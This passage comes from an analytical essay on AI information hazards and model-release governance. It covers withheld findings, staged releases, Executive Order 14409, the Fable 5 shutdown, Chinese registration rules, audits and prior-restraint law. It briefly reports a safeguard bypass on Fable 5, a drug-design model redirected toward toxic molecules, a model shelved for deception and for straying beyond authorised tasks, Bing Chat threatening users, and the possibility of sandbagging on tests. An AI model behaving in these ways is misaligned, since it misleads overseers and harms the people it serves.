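Screening also depends on secrecy. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and want to prevent attackers from easily finding out which ones might let an order through. If 80% of suppliers screen, and each of these catches a dangerous order 90% of the time, a supplier chosen at random would catch the order 72% of the time. But an attacker who knew which suppliers did not screen could avoid being caught by ordering from one of them.

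An attacker whose order is flagged also takes a bigger risk than a chatbot user whose request a filter blocks, because the supplier has checked the customer's identity and the order may go to the FBI. But this approach works only when an attack requires something scarce that suppliers can refuse to sell, so it can't stop someone from exploiting a software flaw with just a computer.

### Findings made with AI

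In 2022, researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had redirected a drug-design AI model to look for toxic molecules. In under six hours, it proposed tens of thousands, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers published the result as a warning but withheld operational details, according to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*. The study showed how easily people could redirect such a model, but nobody made or tested the molecules, so it did not show whether the new ones would be as toxic as predicted.

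In Bostrom's terms, the researchers held back hazardous data but published a hazardous idea. Drug companies and governments could not have prepared for this kind of misuse without knowing about it. But the warning also reached people who had access to a similar model and had not thought of using it this way. Nobody knows how many of these people there were, so it is hard to say whether publication made the world safer.

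A language model might also reveal a danger that its user did not know existed. Esvelt had a rare chance to test this in late 2024, because he had co-written an unpublished report on a new biological threat from hypothetical organisms called mirror bacteria. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025), twelve people with graduate training in biology, who did not know about the report, spent an hour predicting what would happen if somebody released such bacteria. Ten could use the AI model Claude Sonnet 3.5 and web search, and two could use only web search. Esvelt then questioned Sonnet and a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, while trying not to give them hints.

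| Source of the answer | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Biologists with Sonnet and web search | 28.5 |
| Biologists with web search only | 43.5 |
| A magazine article from 2010 | 36 |
| Sonnet, questioned by Esvelt | 80 |
| Haiku, questioned by Esvelt | 5 |

Sonnet often misled the biologists, who tended to accept its first answer. When Esvelt kept asking the same model to give examples and reconsider, it reached the correct conclusion. He suggests that models may pass through four stages. At first they cannot explain a threat. Later they can explain it to an expert who already knows about it, then to an expert who does not, and finally to an unskilled person.

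The evidence for these stages is thin. The web-only group had two people, the study covered only one threat, and Esvelt may have given hints unintentionally. Sonnet graded the answers, including its own. Models have improved a lot since then, so the scores are a poor guide to what current ones can reveal.

Experts who know about a secret threat could give a developer early warning by testing whether they can elicit it from a model. If they can, the developer may have time to add safeguards before a later model makes it widely available. Esvelt proposes inviting biologists to test new models in secure conditions for threats they have kept private. This works only while the threat stays secret. The mirror bacteria report came out in December 2024, so the training data of later models may include its conclusions. Each test also adds to the risk of a leak.

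Among AI findings, software flaws fit existing practice best. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, which it had released only to selected partners, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. The company reported flaws privately to the software's maintainers. Over 99% were still unpatched at the time, so it withheld their details.

For some of these flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a written description of the flaw. The code does not reveal the description, but anyone who later sees the description can check that it matches. This let the company prove what it had found without telling attackers. It planned to publish the descriptions within 135 days of reporting the flaws.

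Google began trying a more open approach in 2025. About a week after reporting a flaw, it names the affected product and the deadline but gives no technical details. Companies that use the product then know to expect a patch, but attackers also learn where to look, which is the attention hazard Bostrom describes.

AI can also find flaws faster than people can repair them. Suppose a small team of maintainers receives 200 reports at once and can fix five a week. By a 90-day publication deadline, it will have fixed about 64, so publishing everything then would expose the other 136. Waiting to publish until all are fixed would take 40 weeks, giving attackers with similar models more time to find the flaws. A developer could help by sending a tested patch with each report and starting with the most dangerous flaws.

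### When there is no patch

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after a dispute about GPT-2, an early language model. In 2019 OpenAI delayed publishing the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two critics, master's students at Brown University, published a copy of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them pointed out that computer security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a software flaw.

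Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison was misleading, because a month is enough only if somebody can use it to fix the problem. They gave the example of criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and which no software update can replace. Physical weaknesses can be just as hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a flaw in the master-key systems used by many large buildings, and the only complete remedy was to replace those systems.

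Detecting misuse doesn't always solve the problem either. Software might identify a fake voice, but using it widely could require monitoring private calls and would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also train their systems to avoid detection. Knowing how to build some weapons barely helps anyone defend against them, just as a uranium centrifuge design doesn't help people build better bunkers.

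They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse overall in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They looked only at security, so the other benefits of publishing could still outweigh the increase in misuse. Warnings can also help when no complete fix exists. Once warned that criminals can fake voices, a company can require staff to call back on a known number before sending money, though this will not stop every fraud.

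Their argument depends on the type of harm, not on whether AI made the discovery. If an AI system finds a flaw in hospital software, the maker can patch it in the usual way. If it finds a way to make a virus more dangerous, publishing the details after 90 days might give attackers instructions years before anyone has a vaccine.

### When a delay is worth having

The value of a delay depends on whether somebody can use the time, and whether attackers are likely to find the same thing before it ends. The half-life formula used earlier for harm works here too. If the chance that no attacker has found it halves every r days, the chance that it is still unknown to attackers after T days is

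2^(−T/r)

The table uses illustrative values of r and assumes that nobody leaks the finding.

| Time for the chance to halve | Still unknown after 90 days | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 13% | 0.02% | effectively none |
| 1 year | 84% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 years | 98% | 93% | 50% |

If the hospitals need 90 days to get and install a patch, and r is one year, they have an 84% chance of finishing before an attacker finds the flaw. If AI models that can find it become widely available and r falls to 30 days, the chance is only 13%. The maker should then tell the hospitals immediately about any temporary protection, such as disconnecting the affected part of the system, even if this gives attackers a clue.

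A long delay makes more sense for a finding that few people could make, if somebody is working on a defence. With r at ten years, a vaccine programme that takes five years has about a 71% chance of finishing first. If nobody is working on a defence, waiting only postpones the danger. Postponing it may still be worthwhile, but that is a weaker reason to keep the finding from researchers who could use it for something else.

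AI developers need somebody to decide whether to withhold dangerous findings. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) suggest that a company's ethics board could write a policy on information hazards and review risky publications. The research company Conjecture has published such a policy, and Schuett and colleagues expect that most AI companies have one but keep it private. When a policy is private, outsiders cannot check how the company decides which findings to withhold or how long it withholds them.

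Such a policy should set a deadline for every finding the company holds back, but the deadline should not always lead to publication. Automatic publication of a software flaw puts pressure on the maker to write a patch, but with a dangerous virus that has no vaccine, nobody could solve the problem in time, even under pressure. The deadline should instead require the company to review its decision, with evidence on whether a defence is now available and whether others have made the same discovery.

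## Deciding whether to release a model, and who decides

A company can withhold a dangerous finding, but if the model that produced it is public, someone else may get the same finding by prompting the model. Controlling findings therefore means controlling who can use the model. The decision about who gets access covers every output the model will produce, including kinds nobody thought to test for.

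The risk of releasing a model depends on how it is released. Suppose people get a billion answers a month from a hosted model, one answer in ten million would seriously help an attacker, and the developer's filter catches 95% of those. Five of the 100 hazardous answers get through that month, and the developer can repair the filter or switch the model off once it notices. If the developer had published the weights instead, users could run the model without the filter, so all 100 would get through and the developer could not prevent more the next month.

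### Releasing in stages

OpenAI's staged release of its language model GPT-2 was the best-known early attempt to spread this decision over time. OpenAI published the smallest of four versions in February 2019 and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Releasing the model in stages let OpenAI learn from each version before publishing the next, though it could not take back any version it had published.

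Releasing a model in stages helps only if the early users would reveal a problem. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of a serious hidden flaw, and a month of limited use would reveal such a flaw 80% of the time. If no flaw appears that month, the chance that the model has one falls to about 0.4%. But trusted partners don't want to misuse the model, so if the flaw mainly interests attackers, they may have only a 20% chance of finding it. A month without a discovery would then lower the chance of a flaw only to about 1.6%. This is why developers hire testers to act as attackers.

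### Developers that hold back their own models

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This gave some defenders a head start on attackers. By June, Anthropic was offering Fable 5 to the public with filters on cybersecurity requests, while its counterpart, Mythos 5, stayed restricted.

OpenAI went further in September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI released a successor,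 GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

These cases show that a developer can stop a release without any law requiring it, even when the product is nearly ready to sell. The developer has the best evidence and can act before anyone outside has the model. But it writes the standard, interprets the results and can change the standard later. Outsiders rarely hear about the models a company released but should have held back.

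One developer's restraint also doesn't stop its competitors from releasing a similar model. Suppose five companies can each build a model that ought to stay private, and each has a 90% chance of recognising this. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. An OpenAI executive made a related point to Politico, quoted in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*: "We don't think any specific lab should be making that decision unilaterally."

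### The voluntary review in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text, which gave federal agencies 60 days to design a review with these steps:

1. The government tests a model's cybersecurity skills using classified benchmarks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
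2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although news reports often described them as a wait before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves. Just Security points out that a model could therefore stay with the government and a few companies indefinitely. The government had reportedly planned a 90-day review and cut it to 30 days after companies objected.

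The order covers only cybersecurity skills. The ability to help someone make a virus more contagious would not make a model a covered model, although this is one of the dangers for which early review matters most.

Section 3 ends with a statement that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of AI models. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a licence this way, because the order relies on no statute that would allow it. The statement limits only what Section 3 authorises, however. Another section preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

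### Nineteen days without Fable 5

At 5:21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. It reportedly gave Anthropic as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans.

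The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique mostly involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all already known, and said other public models could find them too.

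Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter. If the argument was right, the order took little away from attackers. An unnamed White House official gave Politico a different account, calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

Access returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had repaired its filters, and according to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, it had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 became available only to approved American organisations. The government negotiated these terms privately, so the next developer could learn little from them about what the government would accept.

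Earlier review had not prevented the order against Anthropic. The US government was among the testers who together spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and the Commerce Department had a separate agreement to test Anthropic's models before deployment. Wide use exposed an issue that mattered to officials and that the earlier testing had not resolved.

The shutdown was possible only because Anthropic hosted the model and had not published its weights.

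### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. It had planned to release the model to everyone that day, but limited the release at the government's request and told the government who the partners were. The administration approved a broad launch by 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The delay was only about 12 days, but the government had not announced a standard that GPT-5.6 had to meet or a date by which it would decide.

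The agencies finished the framework for voluntary review in August. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that only selected companies would know the details. CBS News found that it was still unreleased on 10 September. In mid-October, Conner could not establish which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether a participating company could still share its model with other governments (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026).

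Keeping the tests secret is easier to justify than keeping the rules secret. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to do badly on them to avoid designation. But knowing how long a review lasts, or how to challenge its result, would not help anyone cheat. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories have complained about the secrecy. The largest companies helped to shape the framework, but a start-up that has never seen it cannot prepare for it.

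### Registration in China

China imposes formal requirements before release. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers public chatbots, and companies register before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

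A technical standard published in 2024 describes the assessment. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Reviewers read a sample of the answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. China therefore limits both failures to refuse and unnecessary refusals, which the American review does not publicly do.

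The limits suit some dangers better than others. A service that answers one in 20 forbidden questions might be tolerable if the answers are merely offensive. But the hypothetical filter described earlier had the same miss rate, and it handled ordinary traffic but failed badly against attackers. The standard also focuses on content, and its first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values". A company can pass by making its chatbot avoid politics, so a pass is little evidence of whether the model can break into computers.

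The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they can keep a chatbot off the domestic market. They seem not to cover a developer that serves only users outside the mainland, or one that only publishes weights, even though publishing weights can't be reversed.

### Five requirements for a fair decision

The power to stop a release can also do harm if officials or executives use it arbitrarily. Five requirements make arbitrary use less likely: a public standard, evidence that the model fails it, a judge who does not profit from the result, a deadline and a right to appeal. The table compares the four kinds of decision.

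| | Developer's own decision | US voluntary review | Fable 5 order | Chinese registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public standard | Yes, but the developer writes it | No | No | Yes |
| Evidence | Extensive tests, published in part | Classified tests of cyber skills | Given verbally, according to Anthropic | Mostly tests of content, run by or for the company |
| Independence | None | From the developer, but not from the White House | From the developer, but not from the White House | From the developer, but not from the ruling party |
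| Deadline | None | 30 days for the first stage, none for limited access | None | None for the security assessment |
| Appeal | None | None in the order | Private negotiation | None in the measures |

The GPT-5.6 case was worse than the US column suggests, because the government made its request before the framework existed, so even the 30-day limit did not apply.

None of the four offers a clear way to appeal. This matters less when the developer makes the decision, because it can change its mind, though users and researchers who want the model cannot force it to. It matters most for the Fable 5 order, which took a product away from hundreds of millions of people. Executive Order 14409 expressly creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue the government for breaking the 30-day limit.

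A proper test of whether a technique makes attacks easier might take weeks, and if the danger is real, attackers could use the technique during that time. This is a good reason to let officials act on weak evidence for a short time, but require stronger evidence if they want to continue.

### Emergency action or licensing without law

The Fable 5 order can be defended as legitimate emergency action, first because of the model's abilities. Two months earlier, Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. Fable 5 was a similar model whose filters made it acceptable for general use, so an official who heard that someone had got past those filters had reason to worry. The suspension was also temporary and ended with better safeguards. Even the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank and fierce critic of the administration, accepts that the action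 may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

The think tank objects to the order's effect on later requests. It argues that once a company has seen a rival lose its main product overnight, a review is voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the Fable 5 order, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 and then waited for approval. The think tank describes the result as a de facto licensing system, in which the president controls the standards, the early users and the release date without authority from Congress.

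*What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation on the day of GPT-5.6's limited launch, reaches the same conclusion. It calls the arrangement an involuntary licensing regime and says that nobody knows the requirements for a licence. It adds that the administration itself does not seem to know what would make it comfortable with a broad release.

OpenAI's compliance is weaker evidence of coercion than these critics suggest. An executive quoted by Just Security said the company was already planning to ask for mandatory evaluation of advanced models, so it might have accepted a short delay anyway. Just Security suspects that large developers may welcome an informal system because they have access to the White House and the label "trusted partner" could protect them from smaller competitors. The clearest test would be a developer refusing a request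 and releasing its model, but that didn't happen in either of the June cases.

Both readings could be true. The Commerce Department could have had good reason to act against Fable 5, and that action could still have made every later request hard to refuse. A government that wanted its requests to be voluntary would need to say in advance when it will use force.

An undefined power is also easy to abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or approving a company in which his family has invested while delaying its competitor. It offers no evidence that either has happened. But if the rules were secret, outsiders would struggle to tell such a decision from an honest one.

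### What the critics would change

The critics mostly want a law that establishes and limits the power to stop a release. The Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, proposes that the government publish which capabilities trigger a review and how severe a bug must be to count as an emergency. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a technical body, would test models, and the Commerce Department could restrict a model only on the basis of the center's written finding. The center currently has too little money and no confirmed director.

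The Atlantic Council would require a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" for an emergency order, and the finding must reach congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence, and the company could appeal.

The 30-day limit would not have affected the Fable 5 order, which lasted 19 days. The requirement of ongoing harm would have mattered a great deal, because Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result. The government might have had to wait for attackers to use the technique before acting, which would make a preventive power reactive. Requiring a finding that severe harm is likely would fit the power's purpose better, though it would be harder for a court to check.

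The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information if it can be used against them. This resembles the concern that lawsuits discourage safety research. The Council argues that thresholds for review should not depend on what companies volunteer, which means the government needs its own way to test models.

The Center for American Progress would likewise give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, including one with open weights. The government would have to disclose each use, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. Judicial review would have been more useful to Anthropic in June than a congressional override, because a court can act within days in an urgent case and Congress rarely does. Anthropic similarly believes the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory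 process based on technical facts.

### Measures that stop a release and measures that only inform

The United States has since added auditors and evaluators instead of a law. They have no power to stop a release, but their reports could give somebody else a reason to stop one.

| Arrangement | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|
| Developer's own decision | Yes, for its own models |
| US voluntary review | Not legally, because the developer can decline |
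| Export-control order | Yes, but it cannot retrieve weights that people have downloaded |
| Chinese registration | Yes, for public services in mainland China |
| Auditors under the White House accord | No, they inform the company and its board |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | No, they inform the company and the public |
| Amodei's proposed law | It would let the government block risky training, but Congress has not passed it |

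The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor to assess it, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

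Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories set their first deadlines on 3 December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
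| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The auditors don't have to finish by any set date, so a company could meet every deadline and still release a new model before its auditor had reported on anything. The last commitment is even weaker, because the companies only "aim" to hold the meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

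The accord could still lead to a stopped release, because a board has the authority to delay a product. Directors who ignored a written warning would be in an awkward position if the product later hurt somebody. This depends on the auditor being competent and willing to displease a client. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the auditors, and has a commercial interest in the answer because Schellman sells accredited AI audits.

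Opinions of the accord depend partly on what people compare it with. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) regards it as a largely positive step towards self-regulation. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, as saying that only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the harm. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start, and it allows for its measures to become law later.

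Evaluators inside laboratories see more than ordinary auditors do. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff of the evaluator METR had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations under which it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

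METR's first results show both the value and the limits of this access. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's judgement on trust.

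Anthropic compared these evaluators to bank examiners who work inside a bank. But bank examiners belong to an agency that can order the bank to stop doing something, while METR can only publish.

### Blocking a model before anyone trains it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a law that would give the government stronger powers. It has five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside laboratories, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and control over the pace of the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

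Unlike the release decisions described so far, acting during training addresses the harm a model can do before its release. The false tip to the Philadelphia police and the four break-ins at other organisations came from internal testing, so a rule about public release would not have prevented them.

But evidence is scarcest at this stage. Before training begins there is no model to test, so officials would have to rely on forecasts from earlier models, which can miss abilities that sometimes appear unexpectedly. They could test partly trained versions during training, but these may be weaker than the finished model. If a government blocked training because of a forecast, it would rarely find out whether the forecast was right. The waiting period needs less foresight, because evaluators would spend it studying an existing model.

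Anthropic has begun trying a weaker version itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company already has an internal 14-day speed limit, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei also disclosed a delay in training. Two weeks may be enough to repeat standard tests and read the results, but Anthropic and the government needed longer than that to settle their dispute over a single jailbreak.

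Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Anthropic could afford audits and delays more easily than a small competitor. A law that applied only to the most capable models would spare most small companies, but it would still burden a newcomer trying to catch up.

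Parekh notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. But Trump has continued to oppose federal AI legislation and could veto a bill.

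## The case against acting before release

Any check before release, including a law that could block training, restricts people because of harm that has not happened yet. Many scholars think governments should rarely do this. Some doubt that anyone can predict the harm well enough. Others object to giving officials control over speech, or expect users and companies to respond in ways that leave people less safe.

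### Learning from mistakes

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case for reacting. He contrasted anticipation, which means trying to prevent errors through central control, with resilience, which means coping with errors as they appear and learning from them. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of several books on risk, quotes his complaint that policymakers want "trial without error".

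Wildavsky argued that a product usually brings both safety and danger, so banning it also allows any harm it would have prevented. In one of his examples, cited by the website Contemporary Thinkers, a government bans a chemical with a slight but well-documented toxicity, and manufacturers may then replace it with one that nobody has studied. He also thought that a system loses its ability to adapt if its parts never face risks. For instance, a hospital that has never had to work without its booking system will probably cope badly the first time it has to.

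Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can predict a danger and know what to do about it. Some AI harms meet both conditions. The misuse of Grok to make sexualised images was easy to foresee, and X's later restrictions showed that the company knew at least some ways to reduce it. Wildavsky's rule therefore supports prevention in that case, but it gives much less support to a rule against dangers that nobody has yet described.

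In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a past record or model good enough to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, so forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, as a matter of principle, that a state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

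Narayanan and Kapoor recommend building resilience, by which they mean preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Their proposals include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders who want to use AI. Most of this work happens before any harm occurs but leaves developers free to release their models. They expect these measures to be useful however AI develops. They are more cautious about another of their proposals, encouraging open model releases, because it could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

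*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) sets out three features that make an intervention harder to justify: acting on anticipated harm, restricting people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypassing the normal lawmaking process. The order that shut down Fable 5 arguably had all three. A testing requirement passed by a legislature would avoid the third.

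Kapoor and Narayanan also note that automated tools have long found software flaws at a scale no human could match, and that anybody could download these tools. Defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was much rougher, with 15-year-olds able to bring down major websites. Defenders also need time to fix flaws once they find them, as the backlog of unpatched flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview showed.

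The best reply to Wildavsky is that a society can learn only from mistakes it survives. He and Weiner had considered this problem ten years earlier in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), where they imagined a society so fragile that the slightest error could cause a catastrophe. They wrote that such a society would need to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover". Much of the argument about AI is over whether any of its risks are of this kind. Bengio and colleagues think a loss of control over autonomous systems could be, while Narayanan and Kapoor are more worried about people using AI to exploit or attack each other.

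A mistake that people survive can also harm some of them more than others. Short objects that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society and said little about who received each. X learned from the Grok episode that it needed stronger safeguards, but the harm fell on the people in the pictures. A reviewer in the law journal Jotwell makes the related point that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

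Waiting for better evidence also has a drawback, because the evidence may not arrive by itself. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Tobacco companies spent decades demanding more proof in order to delay regulation.

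A good safety record can mislead people too. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before its crew died on the tenth in 1986. If each flight had a one in ten chance of disaster, there would still be about a 39% chance of nine safe flights.

Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about how they do it. They accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone the first kind, such as a ban on releasing certain models, but think it is a reason to adopt the second kind immediately, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing knowledge. Their reply to the problem of limited knowledge therefore supports compulsory testing before release more strongly than a power to block release.

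A government could require tests first and later add a power to block releases, once it knows what the results mean. This sequence is reasonable for harms that people can recover from, but for other harms the government would have to add the power before it had conclusive evidence.

Resilience also needs competent government. Kapoor and Narayanan say that it requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and officials to spread warnings quickly, and that the US government has a poor record at these things. They conclude that the government should improve. Until it does, an official who chooses resilience over a release limit may get very little resilience.

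### Free speech and prior restraint

American law generally governs speech reactively and strongly discourages governments from stopping it before publication. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a state law under which a judge had shut down a newspaper that accused Minneapolis officials of protecting gangsters. The officials could still sue for libel after publication, but the state could not suppress future issues. The Court allowed for rare exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from revealing in wartime when troop ships would sail.

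The Court applied the same principle in 1971 to the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Nixon administration had obtained court orders that stopped *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from publishing it. Fifteen days after the first order, the Court ruled six to three for the newspapers because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the orders. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

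The government came closest to meeting that standard in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons even if a private citizen works it out.

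Judge Robert Warren did not think the article would let someone build a bomb at home, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He blocked it in March, reasoning that wrongly stopping the article would restrict free speech, while wrongly allowing it could contribute to a nuclear war. His reasoning resembles the decision rule for a single AI output, in which a very large possible loss justifies withholding something that is probably harmless.

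In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter by Charles Hansen, another amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, so no appeal court decided whether the order was lawful. The order had kept the article out of print for about six months, and *The Progressive* published it in November.

The Progressive case supports both sides. A court was willing to stop publication when the possible harm was large enough. But two people had reached similar conclusions without official access, so suppressing one article could not keep the information secret for long. A country that wanted a hydrogen bomb also needed nuclear material and engineers, so governments had other ways to prevent the harm.

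### Whether an AI output counts as speech

The newspaper cases concerned words that people had written. Mark and Scher (2025) favour restricting dangerous models, but in *Governing AI R&D* they expect American courts to protect text that people create with a language model, much as courts protect writing done with other tools. They do not expect courts to give the model its own speech rights.

American courts have begun to draw a similar line. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, the company argued that its chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to hold that the words were speech at that stage of the case, although the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. In August 2025 a federal judge in California struck down on free speech grounds a state law against deceptive election content.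 The plaintiff in that case, *Kohls v. Bonta*, had made a parody video of Kamala Harris with an AI-generated voice.

Both decisions came from trial courts, so neither binds other courts. The parody was clearly a person's speech, because its creator chose the message and used AI to express it. With most chatbot answers, the user chooses the question but the model produces the words, so the user's right to receive information may be a better argument than anyone's right to speak.

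The law on models themselves is just as unsettled. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export encryption software. A federal court agreed that his source code, the version people read and write, was speech. The appeal court distinguished it from object code, which only gives instructions to a machine. Although the case is not binding precedent, Mark and Scher rely on it to conclude that the US Constitution probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. If they are right, a government could more easily stop a company from publishing weights than stop a scientist from publishing a paper on how to train the model.

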